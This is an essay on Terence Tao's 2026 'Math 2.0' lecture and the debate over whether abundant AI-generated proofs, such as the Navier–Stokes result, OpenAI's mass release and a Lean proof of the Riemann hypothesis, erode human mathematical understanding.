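# Terence Tao's "Math 2.0" lecture and the debate over what makes a proof valuable

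## The lecture and the events that led to it

Terence Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. He works on harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory, and received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. On Friday 9 October 2026 he gave a public lecture, "Math 2.0", in Beckman Auditorium at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The lecture was about the effect of artificial intelligence on mathematical research, and one sentence in it drew particular attention. Tao (2026) wrote in the slides, *Math 2.0*, that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. Problem-solving here means finding proofs for questions that nobody has yet answered, which AI systems had begun to do in bulk. Blind optimization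 means maximizing that one measure without checking whether doing so still serves the goals behind it. Tao's reason was that solved problems had only ever been a proxy for those goals.

The lecture was part of a public series run by the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), whose speaker the year before was Kip Thorne, a Nobel laureate in physics. General tickets were $25 and student tickets $5. Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* page had advertised a different talk, "Machine Assisted Proof". Its abstract promised a survey of how mathematicians use computers, from calculation to generative AI, and some speculation about the future. The abstract contained no warning. In a blog post the day after the lecture, also titled *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) explained that he had planned the talk more than a year earlier, for a date in May. It was postponed to October, and he changed it significantly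 because of "recent events", which he did not list.

Hartnett described Tao's embrace of proof-checking software in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. In March 2026, Tao appeared on a forum run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), he was using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year before.

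### Proofs, open problems and Lean

A proof is an argument that reaches a statement step by step from definitions and earlier results, so that anyone who accepts the starting points must accept the conclusion. For example, a short proof that goes back to Euclid shows that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when you divide it by any prime on the list, so any prime that does divide it is missing from the list. An open problem is a precisely stated question for which nobody has yet found a proof. Historically, such proofs were rare and difficult to find. Tao noted that mathematicians may disagree about which questions are interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof.

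Mathematicians' careers have depended on that agreement. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes an "ownership culture" in which a mathematician's standing depends on proving results first and on a record of publications. In a prominent example, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In return for credit, authors were expected to understand the argument they published, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it, a rule restated in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). After a significant advance, they would also travel to seminars and conferences to explain it and answer questions. There was little need to reward the explaining separately, since whoever had found a hard proof could usually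 explain it.

Human referees have traditionally checked proofs, but they are slow and sometimes miss errors. A proof assistant is software that does the checking mechanically, and Lean is the best known. The user writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in Lean's language, and the program rejects any step that does not follow. This lets mathematicians break a large problem into small chunks, solve them one at a time and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is correct. According to Hartnett, this was a good part of the appeal.

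People still have to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* mentions in parentheses. This step is important because a file that omitted one condition of a prize problem could pass every check and still prove a different theorem. A successful check, known as formal verification, establishes only that the theorem is correct, and it can succeed even when no human has understood the argument.

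### The Navier–Stokes announcement and the dispute over credit

All of this came together in September, over a question about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter rather than separate molecules. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft and weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth remained unknown, and the Clay Institute put the question on its list. Of the four versions in the official statement, A and B require a proof that smoothness lasts. C and D require a proof that it can break down, and they allow an outside force to act on the fluid if that force is smooth.

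On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof of C and D, together with a version in Lean. The proof shows that a fluid that begins at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy throughout, can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound within a finite time. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. OpenAI produced the proof with an internal model that outsiders could not use. The model ran as thousands of agents, or copies that work in parallel, use tools and exchange messages.

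According to OpenAI's log, staff started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents and added some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. After nearly 100 agents settled that problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler result in their prompts. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the rest. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. Formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, more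 than the prize is worth. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The mathematics built on earlier work by two researchers in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had found a way to build a singularity out of an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth. The missing step was to get the same cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

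About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced that he and Levent Alpöge had taken that missing step for the Euler equations and resolved some closely related problems. Alpöge works at Anthropic, OpenAI's largest competitor. The pair had used models from several companies, including OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work, and whether the pair's private material in Codex could have played a role. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because of Alpöge's employer, and that when Buckmaster threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

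OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, but pointed out that its own Euler result has no such force and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Comparing the finished proofs cannot settle that question, because data can influence a model's training without leaving a trace in any particular proof. The rumour is not in dispute, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company launched its effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem.

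The state of the papers may be more relevant to the later argument about what a proof is worth. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two planned to work on a more elegant write-up. Then word of their progress reached OpenAI and, according to Quanta Magazine, the two mathematicians felt they had to publish sooner. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three resulting papers as "AI slop". A correct, machine-checked proof had existed for two weeks, but the race cut short the work of explaining it. This is a single case, based largely on one side's account of a dispute, but it resembles the problem that Tao described at Caltech a month later.

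### From the declaration to the lecture

Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, issued a declaration on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it they already called problem-solving a "proxy" for understanding. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced that it held many further results, without giving details, and the Advisory Group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like. More than 600 replied. On 29 September, AGMAI published recommendations for any AI lab with significant influence on mathematics, preceded by a request that labs ideally stop testing advanced problems on models that the wider scientific community cannot use.

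OpenAI went ahead and, on 6 October, released more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, puts the number of findings in them at over 350. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which wants a science centred on human understanding, objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and that OpenAI was claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's first request (AHM, 2026). The AHM called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao gave his lecture two days later, on 9 October.

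### The reception, and the debate already under way

Tao put his slides online on 10 October, and readers began to comment on the post. In the blog's list of recent comments, remarks on "Math 2.0" appear among remarks on posts from the preceding weeks about the AHM statement, what to tell students, the reliability of Lean and a proposed "CERN" for AI-assisted science. Regular readers met the lecture as part of this longer discussion. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered the discussion on 11 October. Its article *陶哲轩博客爆上热搜！25万数学博士临绝境，必须放缓AI* (2026) depicts leading mathematicians, physicists and AI figures quarrelling in the blog's comments over whether mathematics will survive.

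The outlet QbitAI published a full write-up of the lecture the same day, also in Chinese. 文婷 (2026), in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*, reported the warning about blind optimization, the change of title, and a thought experiment about a cancer therapy that passes its trials although nobody understands how it works. The article is less reliable on Tao's politics. It credits him with founding the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) and issuing its protest, but AHM signed the statement as a "Communications Working Group" and did not name him. The confusion may have started because Tao's blog had carried the text on 7 October. English-language reporters were focused on OpenAI. The New York Times report had come out before Tao spoke, and on 12 October Cawley (2026), in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, led with the company's solutions and the trouble they might cause.

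Much the same is true of the essays that other people published on Tao's blog after the lecture. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a theoretical physicist's satire dated 15 October, is about the 6 October release. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), which is far more cheerful, opens with the same release and asks why some mathematicians are so unhappy. Both essays are relevant to the lecture's argument, but neither is a reply to it.

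Most of the debate was under way before Tao spoke at Caltech, and he had helped to start it. In a talk that spring, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he suggested giving lower priority to optimizing at the level of single problems, because it was "beginning to conflict" with the good of the wider system. In July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia to assume that AI would soon manage a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and to think instead about goals and values. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) is about that talk. Guillen (2026) began *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, an essay on the subject, during the congress and had written most of it by the end of August, before OpenAI's proof became known.

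The debate intensified in September. Within four days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, were asking whether a certified answer amounts to a solution. A week later, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, described the idea that proofs are a proxy for understanding as already circulating in the community. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, noted many declarations and open letters over the preceding months, with a spike after 8 September. Two days after the lecture, Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, described a "month or two" of abundant opinion. On 5 October, the day before the mass release, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the tone of the community's responses "generally positive and encouraging".

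The lecture's central idea was therefore not new to Tao or his readers in October, but his wording had become stronger. In the spring he said that a conflict was beginning, and by October he was calling further blind optimization "actively harmful".

Tao sounded more at ease in November, when he spoke at Harvard on Monday the 16th. The talk was officially about his new book, *Six Math Essentials*, but he spent the first half hour on AI. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reported the same account as at Caltech: mathematicians had lived for millennia with a scarcity of proofs, and AI was becoming very good at the objectively verifiable part of the work, in a way that "does not produce human understanding". But he called the future "quite bright". He said the frontier would keep expanding and AI still could not write a good textbook. He also described an experiment that mathematicians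 have never been able to run, applying a single method to a thousand problems to see where it works, much as a drug trial tests one treatment on many patients. At present, he joked, that would take a thousand graduate students. When Lauren Williams, the Harvard mathematician who shared the stage, asked how students should use AI, Tao told them to sort what they do into skills they want to keep and skills they are willing to lose. He uses AI for most of his own coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.

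## The argument step by step

On his slides, Tao led up to the warning in stages. Written out as numbered claims, the argument of the lecture runs as follows.

1. Proofs of open problems used to be scarce, and AI has made them abundant.
2. Solving problems is only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals.
3. The proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, but it is misaligned now that they are abundant.
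4. Pushing problem-solving further, alone and blindly, therefore damages the long-term health of mathematics.

Conclusion: mathematicians should stop organising their profession around solved problems and build "Math 2.0", in which AI helps to sustain human understanding.

Tao argues that proofs have become abundant because they suit machine learning unusually well. A computer can check them, producing them requires no experiments, and an enormous amount of the literature is digital. AI companies therefore prioritize mathematical problem-solving over applications that lack one of these features. Tao wrote that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation, but he calls proofs abundant because they arrive faster than people can check, explain and absorb them.

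In his Stanford talk that spring, Tao distinguished a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, from its implicit goals. A mathematician who spends months on a conjecture also learns which technique overcomes which difficulty, how the proof connects to earlier work and what to ask next. A solved problem was therefore good evidence that somebody had learned these things. An AI system can produce the proof without anyone learning them, and then the solved problem is evidence of very little. According to the Simons Foundation, Tao said at the July congress that mathematicians had relied on outcomes to show the value of their work, and that this worked until people learned to "automate outcomes without process".

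Tao did not mention the cancer therapy from QbitAI's write-up in his own post about the lecture, but he did describe the subject it would illustrate, the role of mathematical understanding in "advancing and aligning" applications. The example adds patients and engineers to the people who might lose out, but the claim about harm to mathematics itself does not depend on it.

### The missing steps

A measure can stop working without doing any damage, just as a broken thermometer does not make the room colder. If AI has broken the link between solved problems and understanding, it follows only that we learn little about the state of mathematics from a new solution, and perhaps that the solution adds little to it. This is the weak reading of Tao's sentence. Sanderson came close to it three weeks before the lecture, when he wrote that proofs generated without understanding lose value as a proxy.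 On the strong reading, further solutions leave mathematics with less understanding than it would have had without them. Tao's words "actively harmful" commit him to the strong reading.

To reach that conclusion, Tao needs some premises that the numbered claims leave out. One is that expert attention, students and prestige are limited. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay he wrote in August 2026 from his congress lecture, he calls expert human attention a "scarce resource". The Fields medallists' declaration that he posted in September calls students and ideas the profession's "most precious resources". He also has to assume that these resources go to whatever the measure favours. At Stanford, he said that the whole social system of mathematics rewards being first.

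The argument also fails if AI can take over digestion, since explanations would then keep up with proofs. Tao said in the same talk that AI had sped up finding and checking proofs, but that digestion had "not budged". When asked whether developers could train models to digest proofs by rewarding them for it, he said no. He expected the models to produce papers that looked like explanations but stressed the wrong things.

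One of his examples shows how these assumptions work together. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof is spread over a great many papers. Suppose an AI system translated all of them into a million lines of tangled Lean code. Mathematicians would have confirmed that the classification is true. But anyone who then wanted to write a clean, readable version could no longer get the credit for being first, and would find far fewer volunteers to help. Tao called this an "incentive gap".

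The link between prestige and the measure is probably the easiest part to attack, because mathematicians control it. Calegari pointed out that they have much more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies, and argued that they should focus their efforts on the former. If departments gave good explanations the kind of credit they have given new proofs, as Sanderson proposes, being second would no longer be a reason to stay away. Tao seems to accept this, since in the August essay he predicted trouble "in the absence of suitable policy and cultural changes". His warning is therefore best read as a claim about mathematics under its present rewards. Changing the rewards would not immediately create more referees, though, so some of the congestion would remain.

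### What the wording includes

Tao qualified the sentence heavily, and omitting the qualifiers changes his claim. The words "further" and "now" limit it to effort from that point on. He thought solved problems had served well as a proxy under scarcity, so he was not criticising the generations who built careers on them. Nor was he calling existing AI proofs worthless.

"Blind" means failing to check the effects, and "alone" means funding or rewarding only solving. One can occur without the other. A company that paid experts to explain every proof it released would not be pursuing solutions alone, but it would still be optimizing blindly if it never checked whether anyone understood the explanations.

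The word "long-term" leaves room for short-term gains. An engineer may use a result this year even if no one understands its proof, but if a generation of students never learned from hard problems, the harm would show only later. The long time frame also makes the sentence hard to test. According to the declaration that Tao posted, some mathematical ideas take decades or centuries to become tools that everyone uses. The harm he alleges is to the health of mathematics, not to the world as a whole, so an AI developer could accept the whole sentence and still reply that the abilities models gain from mathematics are more valuable elsewhere.

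Some posts on the Erdős problems website, a database of about a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős, are a clear example of what Tao condemns. In his Stanford talk, Tao read out a typical message. Its author had used GPT-5 "many many times", obtained a bound and run several AI-based checks, but had no time to verify the proof carefully and asked others to do so. About 20 such submissions were waiting. Each author gets the credit for a solution, while volunteers have to check and explain it.

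In a project he started himself, by comparison, Tao generated 22 million questions about whether one law of algebra implies another. One example is whether a commutative operation, which gives the same result in either order, must also be associative (it need not be). Volunteers settled all the questions within three months, mostly with conventional theorem-proving software, and about 100 hard cases needed human attention. Tao then used the collection for a contest to improve open-source AI models. Without help, such a model judged 55% of the statements correctly, barely better than chance. The best one-page "cheat sheets" raised this to between 80% and 90%.

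Tao called unrestricted AI use "fine" here, even though the contestants push a score as high as they can. Nobody hoped to learn from 22 million separate proofs, so the machines don't displace the work of digesting them. He made the same distinction for formalization. Any AI tool will do if the only aim is to confirm that a theorem is true, but people have to direct the work themselves if they also want readable and reusable code. He would also let AI do the tedious recalculation of constants in some parts of number theory, which he compared to updating a spreadsheet. For the August essay, Tao used AI to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper.

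### What would refute each claim

The claim of abundance would fail if mathematicians were explaining AI proofs about as fast as they arrive, or if the successes stopped. The successes seemed to be stopping in March, when Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, but that solutions by AI alone had stopped. In systematic trials, he said, a tool solved any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. By his Stanford talk, the pace of solutions had picked up again.

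Part of the claim that solving problems is only a proxy cannot be refuted, because no experiment can show what mathematicians ought to value. But counterexamples could refute the word "only". If results that nobody understands keep proving useful, solutions have some value of their own. Tao conceded this at Stanford, where he said that the tangled classification would in some sense be "better than not having it". In August he still listed solving problems among the goals of mathematics, each of which had served as a proxy for the others, but by October he called it "only a proxy". The argument requires only the weaker claim that most of a solution's value used to lie in what came with it.

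To test the claim of misalignment, one could take problems of similar difficulty, some solved by people and some by AI, and count the talks, simpler proofs, and papers reusing the method that followed within a few years. If the AI solutions led to just as much, the proxy would still be accurate. The result would also count against Tao if many of the human solutions had led to none of these, because the proxy would then never have been accurate and AI would only have exposed that. Tao's own test for a single proof is whether somebody can give a talk about it and take questions.

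The claim of harm is the hardest to check, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Sites with different AI policies allow a rough comparison. The Erdős website welcomes some AI contributions, while MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, is much more restrictive. Tao observed that such restrictive forums get few AI solutions and no congestion. If explanation and the supply of newcomers held steady in the areas that receive many AI solutions, the weak reading might still hold, but the strong one would not. If both increased, further solutions would be beneficial.

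A member of the Stanford audience gave a reason to expect an increase. Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced numbers inside large sets, first had a complicated and opaque proof. More illuminating proofs came later, and mathematicians celebrated them even though the theorem was no longer new. This is a good objection because it shows that later proofs have sometimes been rewarded. Tao agreed that a bad first proof can inspire better ones, and said that AI proofs were already beginning to do so. But he answered that if there are 10 or 100 results of that stature and only one person able to digest them, most will go undigested. That answer alone supports only the weak reading, because a backlog of unexplained proofs leaves mathematics no worse off unless it also draws people away from work they would otherwise have done.

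### How Tao reached this view

In the October lecture, Tao could object to the pursuit of solutions for their own sake and still hold his earlier hopes for collaboration and verification. The lecture can look like a reversal because a June 2026 Quanta Magazine article by Hartnett called him an "evangelist for AI in math". The article describes a panel in November 2014 where Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds and that computers, rather than human referees, might check their papers. His fellow laureates were incredulous. The idea that the goals of mathematics tend to advance together is older still. In August, Tao traced it to his 2007 essay "What is good mathematics?"

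In early 2026 Tao was mostly hopeful about AI. In March he spoke on the OpenAI forum with Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, about literature searches, code, attempts at proofs and the many minor problems that few people have time for. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026), from the same month, was more critical. It noted that people were questioning the reasons for developing AI so quickly, given the resources it consumes and the threat to skilled workers' livelihoods.

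Patel raised the idea of the proxy in his interview with Tao. He suggested that a proof of a Millennium problem matters for the techniques people discover on the way. Tao agreed and called the problem "kind of a proxy for measuring progress". He added that getting answers right away "may actually inhibit" the process by which mathematicians build intuition. He then turned to the large-scale experiments that excited him, which he would describe again at Harvard.

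By early May, Tao had expanded the aside into an argument about whole systems. He compared AI to the arrival of cars in cities with nineteenth-century streets. Each driver gets a faster vehicle, but traffic gets worse, and the streets may carry fewer people than before. He argued that faster proofs could clog mathematics in the same way. In the same argument, he described the incentive gap and said that getting better at an explicit goal "may actually be detrimental" to the broader ones. He wanted separate lanes, some with unrestricted AI and some for "pedestrians" only.

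The August essay is more cautious. Tao kept the congress lecture's assumption about what AI would soon be able to do, but told readers they need not believe it or wish for it. He wrote that, under this assumption, excessive optimization of one or two goals "may cause" the others to diverge. The caution was probably tactical, since he had already said in May that mathematics was entering an era of proof abundance, and he explained in the essay that arguments over what AI can do were getting in the way of discussing values.

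The "may" disappeared in September, when the 25 medallists said in the declaration Tao posted that the push by AI companies to use mathematical problems as a benchmark, or test, of their models "is detrimental" to mathematics. They were less certain about how the damage would happen, writing that mass production "could destroy fertile ground". In October, Tao made the claim of harm in his own name, without hedging, and extended it from the companies' conduct to blind optimization by anyone. The Navier–Stokes proof, the quarrel over credit and OpenAI's mass release had all come between the August essay and the lecture. Those events are good evidence that solutions had become abundant, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the losses Tao had in mind would take years to appear.

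## Whether proofs are now abundant

Tao's first premise is that AI supplies proofs faster than people can deal with them. This can be true even if AI fails at most of the problems it tries. A company whose model solves one problem in ten will still produce more proofs than its readers can handle if it tries thousands of problems cheaply. The premise therefore depends on how many correct proofs arrive, what they cost and how much work they leave for people. The success rate matters more to a different claim, that AI can now solve almost any problem people give it.

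Even fierce critics of the AI companies accept much of the premise that proofs are now abundant. The 25 Fields medallists whose declaration Tao posted in September granted that models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

### Why mathematics was an early target

On his Caltech slides, Tao listed three features that make proofs well suited to machine learning: objective verifiability (a computer can check a proof), digitizability (producing one requires no experiment), and a large body of high-quality data in the digital literature. In his August essay, he attributed the quality of that data to the centuries mathematicians spent building and rebuilding the theories on which developers now train their models.

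A model trained only on text learns to write things that look like proofs. Tao warned in the same essay that generative AI optimizes for the appearance of a good answer, which is dangerous in mathematics because one false step ruins an argument. Developers correct for this with an automatic checker, which accepts or rejects each proof the model proposes, and they use the results to train the model further. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, describes proof assistants as both a source of feedback for learning and a way to check finished proofs. One of its early examples is GPT-f, which searched for proofs in a formal language called Metamath. GPT-f found 23 proofs of known theorems that were shorter than the existing ones, and they were accepted into the main Metamath library.

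Trial and checking has a weakness at the start, when a model fails at every hard problem and has no successes to learn from. Programs that play chess or Go get around this by playing against themselves, which guarantees an opponent of about the right strength. Theorem proving has no opponent, so in early work on formal mathematics, OpenAI instead used a collection of problem statements of varying difficulty. The model solved the easy ones first, and training on those successes enabled it to solve harder ones. Nobody had to supply proofs for the collection, so another round of attempts mainly required computing time. A developer training a model on drug design this way would have to wait for laboratory results after every attempt.

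One remaining obstacle was that mathematicians write in prose and proof assistants read code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recruited a couple of hundred students a year at Imperial College to type the undergraduate curriculum into Lean, and they finished in 2023. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reports that automatic translation from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean began to work in earnest only in 2026, and describes this as one of the main reasons progress has been so fast since. Buzzard had started to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, on a multi-year grant. In September 2026, word came that Claude, Anthropic's model, had completed the formalization.

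### First Proof

Most announcements of AI solutions come from a company that chose the problems, ran the model and decided what to publish. First Proof is an independent project designed to avoid this. Each batch has ten research-level problems from mathematicians in a wide range of fields. The contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online, so a model cannot find them in its training data or on the web.

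According to Tao's summary of the second batch in his August essay, the organisers tested four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models that the public could access on 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and quality of exposition, and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Computing cost roughly tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

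This is probably the cleanest evidence available on what AI could do by the spring, because it includes the failures. On three of the ten problems, all four systems failed. At least one system passed each of the other seven, but no single system necessarily passed all seven. Ten problems are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of research problems, which they are not, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 35% to 93%.

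First Proof is also limited as evidence about open problems, because its contributors had already solved every problem in the batch. Each problem therefore had a proof that a present-day mathematician could find, which is not guaranteed for an open problem. First Proof did establish that anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy publishable proofs of some new results, months before OpenAI's internal model became the centre of the debate.

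### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's mass release supplied the missing evidence about open problems, though it came from the company itself. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers therefore covered roughly 9% of them.

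*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down the results four days after the release. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of everything the model attempted) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim. This matters because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through candidates, while a general proof has to cover every case.

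OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells by subscription. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result, similar to the costs in First Proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports, from the company's account, that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had taken thousands of agents and several million dollars. Few organisations could produce proofs in abundance if every problem required spending on that scale.

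Some of the results were major. One of the most important is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros in the strip have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in regions along the strip's edges that are thin and get thinner as you go up. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros.

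The result limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x, and the proof shows that the true count differs from the prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that bound is around 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10^8. In a comment that Leech and colleagues quote, Calegari called the result a very strong intermediate one that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI acknowledged that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to how long it took.

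### How much of the release was correct

By 10 October, 42% of the results, or about 156, had a complete proof in Lean, including the zeta-function paper. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's community library, so the theorem the software checked is unlikely to differ from the one people wanted. An outside programmer had also repeated the check. For the release as a whole, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

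The other 216 or so results still depended, at least in part, on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October, within a day of posting them. Retraction Watch traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Together these make up about 2% of the papers. The true share of faulty papers is probably higher, since readers had had only four days to check them.

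The sign error also shows how mistakes can spread when one system writes hundreds of papers that build on each other. The release includes a 62-page answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether a single algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers from the release that no one had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee would have to check those too.

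Experts were harsher about the writing than about the mathematics. Calegari said the papers contained "some tremendous ideas" but were "atrociously written" and broke the community's rules on crediting earlier work. Calegari welcomes AI in mathematics and argues that mathematicians should not be sad about the release, so general hostility does not explain the criticism. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases, along with money for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The bad writing is evidence for Tao's premise, because a proof that is hard to read takes longer to absorb.

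### The Riemann hypothesis

The October bound on the zeros was the best one known for six weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, wrote in a statement on his website, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had run several proof-checking programs on the code and that every step was valid. The Innovation Insights reported the result on 23 November in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann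 Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

In his August essay, Tao observed that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts have had to find the mistakes by hand or ignore the proofs. Alpöge's proof was far too long for any person to read, yet confirming its steps took a day. People still had to compare the formal statement with Riemann's, but that is a much smaller job. He notes that a Lean version of the hypothesis already existed, with its proof left blank so that others could formalize results that depend on it.

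When Alpöge tried to produce a readable explanation of the proof, it grew past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao had warned in August that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later they had such a proof for the most famous problem in mathematics.

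### Jagged performance

Tao also qualified the premise in his slides. He called AI performance "extremely jagged", meaning astounding at some tasks and inadequate at others, both within mathematics and outside it. The weak areas he listed are tasks that are subjective, depend on interaction with the real world, or have little data. Each lacks one of the three features that made proofs an early target. One would therefore expect jagged performance from training by trial and automatic checking. A proof assistant can reject a false step, but it cannot check whether a definition will be fruitful or an explanation is clear, so it cannot train a model to write good definitions or explanations.

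Even within problem-solving, proofs may be abundant in some fields and scarce in others. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies percolation, the way connected clusters form in random systems, found that the October release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had expected a few. Calegari, however, judged that the release made "barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics.

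The Langlands program fits Tao's statement that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved. He also argued that the frontier can never close, because there are infinitely many problems and no upper limit on their difficulty. That is true, but it does little to weaken the premise that proofs are now abundant, because a reader can face a growing number of proofs while infinitely many other questions stay open.

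### Failures that nobody reports

A more serious problem is that the public record may be distorted by survivorship bias, because a list of announced AI proofs leaves out the problems on which the models failed. In August Tao complained of "severe reporting bias" in the evidence on AI and mathematics. Developers often did not disclose the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help, or how far earlier literature had covered the problem.

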